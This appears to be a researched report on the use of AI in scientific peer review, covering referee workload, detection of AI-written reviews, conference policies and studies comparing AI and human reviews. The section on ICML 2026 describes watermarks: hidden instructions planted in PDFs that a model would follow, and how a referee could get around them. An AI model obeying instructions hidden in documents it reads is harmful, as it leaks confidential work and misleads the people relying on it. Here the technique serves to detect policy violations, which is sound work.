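# Replacing Human Referees with AI: Accountability and the Legitimacy of Peer Review

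## What human referees do and how AI came into their work

In peer review, journals and conferences ask researchers to judge each other's work before publishing it. These researchers, called referees or reviewers, read a submitted paper and report on it. An editor weighs their reports and decides whether to publish the paper. At computer science conferences, where most of the evidence on AI reviewing comes from, an area chair or programme chair has the editor's role. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write similar reports. Many referees already use them, a few venues openly commission AI reports, and some have experimented with AI systems that review on their own. The effect of handing the whole task to AI depends on what referees do now.

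### From submission to decision

A paper sent to ICLR 2027 can serve as the example. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the largest machine learning conferences, and it makes its reviews public. Under its schedule, authors registered an abstract by 18 September 2026, uploaded the full paper by 25 September and saw their reviews on 5 November.

The chairs screen the submissions and reject papers that break the conference's rules, a step known as desk rejection. In the previous year's round, ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, some for citing papers that do not exist. A journal editor can usually also reject a paper at this stage because it does not suit the journal.

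Referees then read the paper separately and fill in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating. On the scale that ICLR used from 2023 to 2025, a 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold, a 6 meant just above it, and an 8 was a firm vote to accept. Journal referees mostly write free prose. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) split the reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms and found a median of seven per report. One referee asked whether the authors' method would extend to more demanding calculations and wanted it compared with an established way of simulating molecules.

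After the authors reply, referees may change their ratings. Among papers that reached a decision in 2025, 69% of ratings stayed the same, 30% rose and 1.5% fell, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026). The exchange seems to matter most when one referee's rating is well below the others. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when the low rating rose and 19% when it did not, though the records do not show whether the new rating influenced the decision or followed it. Many authors with low ratings withdraw before the decision, and in 2025 they withdrew a quarter of the reviewed papers.

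Finally, the area chair reads the reports, replies and discussion and recommends a verdict, and the programme chairs make the final decision. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, 27.4% of all submissions and 39% of those that reached a decision. A journal editor can also ask for a revision, which often goes back to the same referees. Referees formally only advise, but at a large conference their ratings determine much of the outcome. If ICLR 2025 had accepted the same number of papers purely by average initial rating, three quarters of its selections would have been the same.

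Referees mostly work unpaid, and much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Conferences increasingly make reviewing a condition of submitting a paper. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多*, each submission to ICLR 2027 needs a qualified author who promises to review at least three papers, and anyone named on three or more submissions must review at least six. A paper with no qualified author is exempt.

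Venues also differ in whether referees and authors know each other's names. In single-blind review, referees know who wrote the paper, but authors do not know who reviewed it. Double-blind review hides the names on both sides so that an author's fame or employer counts for less. "Open review" can mean that the venue publishes the reports, that the referees sign them, or both. ICLR combines double-blind and open review. Its referees and authors are anonymous to each other during review, anyone can read the reviews, and ICLR publishes the authors' names at the end, even on rejected papers.

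A leak in the 2026 round showed how anonymity protects referees from pressure to change their scores. A user exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's reviews, and released the names of authors, referees and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed at once. ICLR's chairs reset every score to its value before the authors' replies and gave each paper a new area chair.

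### Four purposes of a review

ICLR listed its reasons for reviewing papers in a post on its 2027 submission policies. Those reasons, together with the chairs' distinction between correctness and significance, give four functions of peer review. They are worth distinguishing because a referee's report can serve one well and another badly.

A review can improve the paper, and for this purpose its comments only have to be useful to the authors. Authors know their own work and can disregard a mistaken suggestion, though they lose some time doing so. It therefore matters little whether a person or an AI made the suggestion.

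Catching errors demands more of referees, who have to find a flaw, be right about it and see that it undermines the main claim. An error that every referee misses goes into the literature. The ICLR chairs call correctness "mostly objective" but warn that verifying it can take a huge amount of work.

Certification serves people who cannot assess the paper themselves. Officials, companies, journalists and patients act on research findings, and often all they can see is that the paper passed peer review. Its value to them depends on the quality of the whole review process, including the parts they never look at.

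Referees also help allocate a conference's limited places and its audience's limited attention. The chairs think the most important function of reviewing is to help the community separate signal from noise. Jobs, tenure and grants also depend on the verdict. Papers are judged against each other, so a sound paper can lose its place to a more interesting one. The chairs call this criterion significance, and consider it "entirely subjective" and a matter of a community's shared taste. Allocation also gives authors a personal claim to fair treatment that they do not have when a colleague merely comments on a draft.

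A referee's rating combines all of this into one number. A referee may give a 5 because they suspect an error, think an experiment is missing or simply find the paper uninteresting. Therefore, if AI reviewers write useful comments, that supports using them to improve papers, but using them for certification or allocation needs further argument.

### How far human referees agree

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, measured how much a paper's verdict depends on who reviews it. They had two committees independently review roughly a tenth of the submissions. Both committees followed the same rules, so any difference between their verdicts came from the reviewers and from chance. Kim and colleagues report that the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted, 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021.

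*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) compares this disagreement with chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would each reject about three quarters of the other's choices. The real committees rejected half, which at that acceptance rate puts them about a third of the way from random selection to full agreement.

The two committees' scores also agreed only partly. In 2014 their average scores for 166 duplicated papers correlated at 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. For the 882 papers that both committees finished reviewing in 2021, the correlation was 0.575 before the referees discussed them and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion within each committee hardly brought their scores closer together. In 2021 the committees also largely disagreed on the best work. Each picked between 25 and 29 of the shared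 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists.

Luck affects acceptance mainly for papers between the extremes. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the NeurIPS results, a paper in the top 0.5% is accepted 98% of the time, one that belongs between the top 3% and the top 10% about three times in four, and one from the bottom half 5% of the time. The simulation defines "quality" as whatever referees' judgements have in common, since nobody can observe a paper's true quality. The experiments have the same limit, because they measured agreement, and two committees with the same prejudice would agree perfectly. For the same reason, as Kim and colleagues note, agreement with human verdicts is an unreliable standard for scoring AI reviewers.

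More recent data suggest that the signal in referees' ratings has weakened. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that at ICLR, two referees' underlying judgements of the same paper correlated at 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2027. Up to 2025, the papers moved closer together, with fewer clear accepts and more ratings of 5 and 6 around the threshold. The ratings of any one paper were no more scattered than before, so overworked or careless referees were probably not the cause. In 2027 ICLR also adopted a coarser rating scale and had fewer reviews per paper, and in their simulation those two changes accounted for most of that year's decline. By their model, the chance that a paper in the top tenth is rejected rose from 13% in 2023 to 25% in 2027.

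### The growth in submissions

The reviewing load has grown very fast. Verma reports that AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, cites reports that a review cycle of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) went from about 10,000 submissions to over 17,000. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to take about 60 days to collect 500 papers and now takes 19.

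Arbuzov and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, and then to 30,709 within a year. ICLR had 4,833 reviewed papers in 2023, 18,791 in 2026 and 40,458 in the 2027 round, more than doubling in the last year. Had the 2023 to 2025 trend continued, the 2027 figure would have been around 26,400.

The number of referees has not simply stood still, as people often assume. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) sets the lists of reviewers and area chairs beside the submissions:

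| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Change | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | +60% | 15,671 | 21,575 | +38% |
| Reviewers listed | 8,950 | 18,325 | +105% | 13,640 | 20,518 | +50% |
| Area chairs listed | 624 | 823 | +32% | 1,393 | 1,663 | +19% |

At both conferences, the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers, but the number of area chairs, who are supposed to weigh the reports, did not keep pace. Reviewer counts also don't measure hours or expertise. The ICLR chairs say that expertise is short, and that in a field with many more newcomers than experts, there may not be enough people who can spot a common mistake in experimental design. About a fifth of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who also served as a reviewer.

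AI is only part of the cause. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) traces nearly all the growth in computer science papers to growth in the number of people publishing, and the ICLR chairs agree that much of the rise came before AI tools could contribute seriously to research. They add that these tools now let people produce "paper-shaped objects" in areas they do not understand. It is not known how much of the 2027 jump this explains.

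### How an AI review is made

In the simplest case, a referee gives a chatbot the PDF and asks for a review. More careful systems use software to extract the paper's text, and sometimes its figures, and put them in a prompt with the venue's reviewer guidelines, criteria and review form. The model then writes the report.

The setup for AI reviewing varies between studies and affects what a model can detect. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had models write ICLR reviews one field at a time, with each field building on the earlier ones, but had them write reports in the style of *Nature Communications* in a single pass. They switched off web search so that the models could not look up the original reviews or the decision. Verma's study used the ACL's reviewer instructions and required scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Each model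 reviewed the same manuscript three times because a language model's output can vary from run to run.

Kim and colleagues went further and used agents, which are models that can take a series of actions with software tools. Each agent could open the manuscript, the supplementary files, the figures and the authors' code, run commands, and search the web except the publisher's sites. It could return up to five criticisms under *Nature*'s review criteria and had to support each with quotations. For one chemistry paper, an agent did the kind of check that few human referees find time for. Its criticism was that a central calculation could fail in certain cases. It quoted the manuscript, the relevant lines of the program and the documentation of the software library they relied on, and it reported that a small test had made the code fail.

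An official AI review is a report that a journal or conference commissions itself and labels as AI-written. AAAI-26 produced one for each of the 22,977 papers it sent to review. AI-written reports submitted under a human referee's name are far less visible.

### How many reviews AI writes

The best-known figure for AI-generated reviews comes from ICLR 2026. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that some reviews of a paper he had submitted there were AI-generated and asked for help on social media, as Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) recounts from an article in *Nature*. Pangram, a company that makes detection software, took up the request. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's software labelled 15,899 of 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Baumann,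 Pei and colleagues checked the labels before using them in their own analysis.

Surveys give larger numbers than Pangram's. In one that the publisher Frontiers released in 2025, 53% of reviewers said they used AI in peer review. The two figures are compatible because the survey counts people who have used AI for anything from grammar to the verdict, while Pangram counts whole reviews that a program attributes to a machine. A 2024 text analysis cited by Fichtl and colleagues estimated that between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at major venues showed signs of LLM use.

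Detectors classify a review by its wording, which is a poor guide to who did the thinking. They may label a review "AI-generated" when the referee read the paper closely, made notes and had a chatbot turn them into fluent English, yet miss one whose referee asked a chatbot for a verdict and rewrote the answer by hand. Detectors also make plain mistakes, and ICLR's chairs called their accuracy "far from perfect". The chairs ran two detectors on every review in 2026, told area chairs only about reviews that both had marked as wholly machine-written, and left the area chairs to judge whether those reviews were any good. Sometimes no detector is needed, as when 机器之心 looked at ICLR 2027 reviews that authors had complained about online and found one that opened with "Certainly! Here is a review of the paper".

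Survey findings about LLM use depend on who answers and how frankly. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides a rare case where survey answers can be compared with detected use. In 2026 the conference, which had over 17,000 reviewers, banned some of them from using LLMs and allowed others limited help. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that an anonymous survey afterwards drew 1,486 responses. Of the respondents under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted at least one prohibited use. Baumann and colleagues report that the organisers had also put watermarks in the PDFs to expose reviewers who broke the ban, and flagged about 1% of all reviews as a result. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 22.5%, which is a share of survey respondents under the ban, and people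 who answer a survey about AI may not be typical. Still, a watermark can only expose someone who gives the file to a model, so the 1% is probably closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

ICLR 2027 has tried to establish whether the judgement in a review is the referee's own. A referee who lets a model write or revise any part of a review must disclose it and submit both the assessment they first wrote on their own and the complete record of their exchanges with the model. These documents would provide far better evidence than a detector can, but only if the referee discloses using a model.

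## When assistance turns into replacement

In practice, AI moves gradually from helping with a review to being the reviewer, though ICLR 2027's disclosure rule assumes that someone can say where one ends and the other begins. This scale shows the change, from least to most delegation.

| What the AI does | Who judges the paper |
|---|---|
| Polishes the wording of a review | The referee |
| Explains the paper and finds related work | The referee, relying partly on the AI's explanations |
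| Comments on a referee's draft | The referee, who may revise |
| Writes an extra review beside the human ones | The referees and the editor, who can also read the AI's opinion |
| Takes the place of one referee | The remaining referees, the AI and the editor |
| Takes the place of all the referees | The AI first, then the editor |
| Decides on the paper | The AI |

### From polishing to deciding

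Polishing a review requires only the referee's own text, so the submission can stay confidential. AAMAS's *Reviewer Guidelines*, written for a 2027 conference on autonomous agents, allow AI help only with proofreading and clarity. AAAI has a similar standing rule that lets referees use tools to improve a review's wording but not to generate its content.

A referee who asks a model to explain a paper has to give it the manuscript, and a wrong explanation can lead to a wrong objection. In 2026 ICML let some of its referees do this, provided that the model's operator did not train on what they uploaded. They could ask about mathematical concepts and search for related work, but they could not ask for a summary of the paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that summaries would have worked against their aim of keeping human assessment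 central. However, a referee who asks enough clarifying questions ends up with something close to a summary.

ICLR 2025 ran a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews in which an AI system sent referees feedback they could ignore on what they had written. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the referees who received feedback updated their reviews. According to Dudík, the feedback made reviews longer, and blinded evaluators found them more informative. In later surveys and interviews, referees weighed the gain in efficiency against worries about fairness and accountability. This was clearly assistance, because every referee had written down a judgement before the AI commented. However, a more informative review can still be wrong about the paper, so the result is only weak evidence that AI feedback helps referees catch errors.

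An AI review that only the authors see falls outside the scale, because it never enters the decision. ICLR 2027 offered authors free feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool shortly before the submission deadline. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, promised that no referee or area chair would see the feedback. At ICML, which had run the same programme earlier, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had led them to run new experiments. These figures come from authors who chose to answer, but they suggest that a model can provide a good deal of useful criticism without having any power over the decision.

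AAAI-26 added an official AI review alongside the human ones, and AAAI-27 continued the pilot. None of the large conferences discussed here has formally replaced a human referee with an AI. However, the ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated suggest that some referees have done so on their own. It happens outside computer science too. *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes a graduate student who had waited months for a journal's comments and received AI-written ones: "if I wanted feedback from an LLM I would just ask it".

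A few venues have openly gone further. The medical journal *NEJM AI* has a Fast Track that combines AI reviews with its editors' judgement. Agents4Science, a 2025 online conference for research done mainly by AI systems, used AI reviewers for the first round of assessment and had human experts look at the leading papers.

Humans still make the final decision at established conferences, but AI could start deciding much earlier in the process. Baumann and colleagues note that ICLR 2026 used LLMs to screen papers before review and that conferences rarely disclose such automation. If such a screen rejected papers by itself, an AI would be making final decisions even at a conference where humans wrote every review.

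### A test for effective replacement

Formal replacement is easy to recognise because the venue's rules assign a referee's or editor's task to an AI system. In effective replacement, the rules do not change and a human is still named as the judge, but the judgement is the AI's and the human has not assessed it.

An AI has effectively replaced a human referee if the verdict would have been the same without the human and the human could not defend it from their own understanding of the paper.

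Neither question is enough alone. If a careful referee and a model independently reach the same verdict, the referee's presence makes no difference to that paper, yet the referee did the work and can defend the result. Another referee may review carelessly with an AI's help, taking its rating and subtracting a point on a whim. That changes the verdict, but the referee still cannot defend it.

AI has replaced a referee who gives the PDF to a chatbot and pastes its report into the review form. Anyone could have submitted the same report, and when the authors reply, the referee can only go back to the chatbot for an answer.

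Suppose a referee asks a model for a paper's weaknesses, and it lists one: the authors tuned their method on the test data. The referee confirms this in the experimental section and puts the objection in the review. This is assistance, even though the idea came from the AI, because the referee would have dropped the objection had it been false and can defend it to the authors. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) also accepts a model's criticism if the referee has assessed it independently and can defend it.

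ICML's rules forbade even this, because they banned referees from asking a model for weaknesses at all. The ban has some merit, because the referee checked the problem that the model raised but may not have looked for problems that it missed. In that case, the model's output determined what the referee examined, even though the referee judged the objection properly.

A referee who reads the paper, makes notes, settles on a rating and has a model write up the notes has received only assistance. The main danger is that the model adds a claim or turns a passing doubt into an objection, and ICML warned referees to look out for embellishments. Detectors may also misclassify the review. Dudík cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors frequently classed human-written but LLM-polished reviews as LLM-written.

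The test works better on single judgements than on whole reviews. A referee may assess the experiments personally but accept the model's assessment of the proof without checking it, in which case the AI has replaced the referee only on the proof. It is hard to know what would have happened to one paper without the human, so a long record is more informative. An editor who always follows the AI's recommendation, even when it is plainly mistaken, adds nothing. Because people can learn an AI's arguments and repeat them, a fair check on whether they can defend a verdict should include something the AI's report left out.

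### ICML 2026

ICML banned referees from using LLMs in 2025. That November, the chairs of the 2026 conference surveyed past reviewers and found them divided. In the second of two surveys, which drew 74 responses from 500 invitations, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban for their own reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Agarwal and colleagues also found that about 40% of respondents would be hampered without AI help in writing and might stop reviewing.

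The chairs therefore adopted two policies. Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage. Policy B let referees use them to understand the paper and polish a finished review, but not to suggest strengths, weaknesses or questions, outline the review or write it. Authors could require Policy A for their paper, provided that any of them who were also reviewers were willing to follow it. Dudík reports that this requirement applied to 29.4% of main-track papers. Among reviewers asked for a preference, 16.2% chose Policy A, 33.9% chose Policy B and the rest accepted either.

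To catch violations of Policy A, the organisers hid watermarks in the submitted PDFs. These were instructions that a person reading the paper would not see, but that a model would often follow, leaving a recognisable trace in its output. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use LLMs. A person then inspected every flagged review. The chairs put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

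ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews. Each submission had to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and the heaviest penalty was to reject the submission if that person had written a flagged review. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of 398 reviewers. The rejections also affected their co-authors, whether or not they knew what had happened. Some area chairs had to find new referees partway through the process.

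The episode shows that some referees will hand work to a model after promising not to, even with their own papers at stake, but not how many of them the AI had replaced. The chairs said that a flag meant only that the reviewer had used an LLM at some point in writing the review, and they did not judge the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions. Their method mainly catches people who give a model the PDF and copy out its answer, so the AI had probably in effect replaced the referee in many of the 795 reviews. But a referee who reached a verdict first and then asked the model to draft the text could have been flagged too.

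Detection also missed many violations. The watermarks were publicly known for almost the entire review period, and a referee who knew of them could get around them. The figure of about 1% is a share of all reviews, but only those under Policy A could count as violations, so the rate among them must have been higher. Dudík reports that Pangram's software classed 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% under the permissive policy. If those classifications are correct, nearly half of the reviews under the ban contained some machine-written text. Detector errors may account for part of that share, but it is far above the 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban who admitted using an LLM.

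Policy B was even harder to enforce because once a conference allows AI polishing, signs of AI in the text no longer prove a violation. Reviewers who admitted breaking the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

The organisers had assigned the policy at random for some papers and reviewers, which let them compare the results. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Of the reviewers surveyed under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using an LLM, about four times the share under the ban. Allowing limited help thus changed how referees worked much more than it changed acceptance rates or average scores. This is reassuring about assistance but weak evidence about replacement, which both policies prohibited. Similar averages also don't rule out differences in which papers were accepted.

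### What conferences have decided since

*New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, announces new rules for the conference, which has a submission deadline of 22 January 2027, so the 2026 scheme may not carry over. Other conferences have set different limits.

In 2025, NeurIPS told referees not to share submissions with any LLM. NeurIPS (2026) kept the ban but planned an experiment that would allow a single approved model, and only on papers where NeurIPS gave explicit permission. Under the published design, referees and authors choose whether to take part. For each paper, a participating referee is randomly assigned to work without AI, with a model and minimal guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition applied.

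Referees given minimal guidance could use the model for anything from explaining an equation to supplying the main criticisms. How close the experiment comes to replacing them therefore depends on what they ask. NeurIPS logs every exchange along with the final review, so its researchers should be able to see which criticisms came from the model, something ICML's watermarks could not reveal.

For the 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) required referees to disclose LLM use and take responsibility for the output. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* for 2027 adds the self-written assessment and applies to area chairs as well as referees. Senior chairs can compare that assessment with the final review. They treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation and may reject all of the offender's own papers. The policy allows AI to polish or write up a judgement the referee has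 already formed. However, a referee determined to cheat could have a model write the first assessment as well, and the chairs would then have to rely on detectors again.

The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, comes closest to the test for effective replacement. It allows AI to assist referees but not to substitute for their own reading and assessment, and it requires them to independently verify any AI analysis they rely on. Under this rule, a referee could adopt the checked objection that ICML's rules prohibited.

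AAAI-27 gave AI the largest official role of these conferences. AAAI describes a first phase with two human reviews and one official AI review, which contains no rating or recommendation. Referees could read the AI review only after submitting their own, so it could not shape their first impressions. A senior committee member then decided whether the paper advanced to the second phase. If a paper was rejected at this point, its authors had no chance to respond.

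AAAI states that "no human reviewers are being replaced by AI reviewing". Whether this is right depends on how many people would otherwise have reviewed each paper. According to the call for papers, papers in earlier years normally received at least two reviews in the first phase, and by that standard the AI replaced no one. But on its page about the review process, AAAI (2026) promises every paper three reviewers in the first phase. If the AI is the third, it takes a place that a human might have filled.

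AAAI also planned to give senior committee members AI-written summaries of the referees' discussions. A committee member who reads only the summary depends on the AI to report accurately where the referees agreed and differed. If the summary omits a correct objection that only one referee raised, the person making the recommendation may never learn of it. ICML, by contrast, barred its area chairs in 2026 from any use of generative AI in their work.

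## How AI reviews compare with human reviews

Venues wrote most of these rules with little evidence about the quality of AI reviews. In 2026 several teams compared AI and human reviews of the same papers. The AI reviews were better in the largest comparisons, although they had faults that good referees mostly avoid, and human reviews were better in some smaller studies.

### Claude against well-paid referees

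The most one-sided result comes from King and Worthington (2026) at Harvard University. Their paper, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared Claude with referees working under unusually good conditions. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that gives university researchers comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. King directs the Harvard institute that developed it. Experts in the field choose the reviewers. The service pays reviewers well, asks them to read the whole paper, expects at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high, and former journal editors told King and Worthington that these reviews were among the best they had seen.

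The comparison covered all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten papers had two). Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the first, it had only the manuscript and the instructions that the human reviewers had received. In the second, it had a prompt written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged each pair of reviews. It first decided, from the paper alone, which of seven areas, such as methods, framing or sources, were relevant, so that a review wasn't marked down for not discussing figures in a paper that had none. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each relevant area. Because the order in which two texts appear can affect an AI judge's choice, King and Worthington ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when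 the same review won both times.

King and Worthington expected the AI review to rank higher in some areas, but it ranked higher overall and in every area, in 87% to 100% of pairs. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly selected pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it reflects the preferences of only three people.

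An AI judge may prefer AI reviews because of their writing style. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and separately compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead in both tests. GPT-5.5 had also made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone, so it could not check whether their criticisms were true. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when the judge also had the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

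These checks deal well with wording and length, but they cannot rule out that two models prefer the same kind of content, such as a long list of methodological points over one deep objection. The bioinformatician Heng Li makes a similar complaint in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), citing Baumann and colleagues' criticism of using AI to judge AI reviews because the models think alike. The editors' choices are therefore more convincing than GPT-5.5's, even though there are far fewer of them.

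### Objections to the Harvard result

Within days, other researchers had gone through the paper's appendix and found problems. Erz (2026) collects the main ones in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. An AI had drafted the areas of comparison, and nobody had checked them against criteria people had drawn up independently. The editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. Almost all the papers were quantitative or empirical, although King and Worthington describe a corpus that also includes mathematical modelling and purely qualitative work.

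The AI-drafted criteria cast doubt mainly on the scores for separate areas, less on the editors' choices, and hardly at all on the rate of incorrect claims. Erz also finds a win rate of nearly 100% suspicious in itself. But a win rate measures how consistently a judge prefers one review to the other, so a small but steady advantage could produce a rate that high.

The editors' lack of specialist knowledge is a more serious problem. Li points out that they had not read the papers as closely as an author or referee would, so they could not really judge the scientific depth of a review. An editor can see that a report is clear, specific and thorough, yet miss that its main objection rests on a misunderstanding of the field. Journal editors are often in the same position when they read referees' reports. The preference of the editors in the comparison is therefore good evidence that AI reviews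 would persuade journal editors, which is dangerous if the reviews are wrong.

The mix of papers limits how far the result extends, and it does not show that Claude reviews an ethnography or a work of political theory better than a specialist. The finding is harder to dismiss within quantitative social science. Erz credits King and Worthington with a wide range of robustness checks and, having used AI to review drafts for years, agrees that it is excellent at the task.

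Turner points out that rapidPeer is meant to help authors improve a draft, and its reviewers do not accept or reject papers. They are also instructed to be comprehensive, which suits an AI because it does not tire. King and Worthington discuss journal policy, but they say that their results do not cover the other task of a review, helping editors decide what to publish. They also did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice produced better papers.

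### Rating one criticism at a time

Kim and colleagues asked 45 specialist scientists to rate the quality of individual criticisms in reviews of the 82 *Nature*-family papers. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some written by the original referees and some by the team's AI agents.

Scientists rated each criticism for correctness, significance and evidence. A criticism was correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist then scored each correct criticism for significance, giving it 2 if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it concerned something marginal such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. If a criticism scored at least 1, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A correct criticism earned full marks if it scored 2 and had enough evidence.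 The scientists also picked the best and worst human referees for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

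GPT-5.2 received full marks clearly more often than the top-rated human referee, while the other two models showed no statistically significant difference from that referee. All three models beat the lowest-rated human. The AI reviewers were wrong about twice as often as the top-rated referee, but made up for it by raising more important points when they were right. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review as a whole to be at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, compared with a little under a third for each of the other two models.

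The 60% figure needs care because the agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human referees had no limit. AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average and human reviews 8.8. A reviewer who mentions only the most important problems will have a higher share of important ones. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by top-rated humans and 259 times to GPT-5.2's, so the best referee gave authors about twice as many good criticisms, along with more mediocre ones. The limit explains at least part of this gap. When Kim and colleagues later allowed a GPT-5.4 reviewer up to 15 criticisms, it made about twice as many as under the limit of five, and an AI judge gave full marks to just as large a share of them.

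The AI's advantage also comes largely from the significance ratings, on which the scientists agreed least. On the 27 papers that two scientists rated, the two agreed about correctness for 86% of criticisms but about significance for only 60%. The evidence scores also favour the AI somewhat, since its instructions required supporting quotations and the referees' did not. Because all 82 papers were eventually published, the study cannot show whether an AI would have recognised a paper that deserved rejection.

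### What AI reviewers get wrong and what they catch

The scientists' written comments help explain the numbers. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviews into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 complaints, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2's review criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep this information internal and do not normally have to release it. The expert considered the criticism irrelevant to this paper, though it is reasonable by general standards of open science.

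Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper, and 37 more described complaints by the AI that something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the volume of material, because an agent with more files than it can hold in its working memory summarises them and loses details.

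The comments also contained 132 compliments. The scientists most often praised the AI's scrutiny of statistics and methods, followed by its reading of the authors' code. In a paper on simulating electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared a central formula with the published program and found that readers could not tell which of two versions the authors had run. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long.

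About a quarter of the AI's criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of these were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that the referees had criticised, but made only 46% of the same specific criticisms. An author whose three referees were replaced by three AIs would therefore miss about half of the referees' criticisms. Some of that loss would happen with any change of reviewers, since one human referee raises only about a quarter of another's points. But AI reviewers repeat each other much more than humans do, and Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement referees rather than replace them.

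### The AAAI-26 pilot

At AAAI-26, AI reviewed papers that had not yet been accepted or rejected. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering its problem framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The system could search for related work and run code to test calculations. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All 22,977 reviews were completed in less than a day and cost under a dollar each, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

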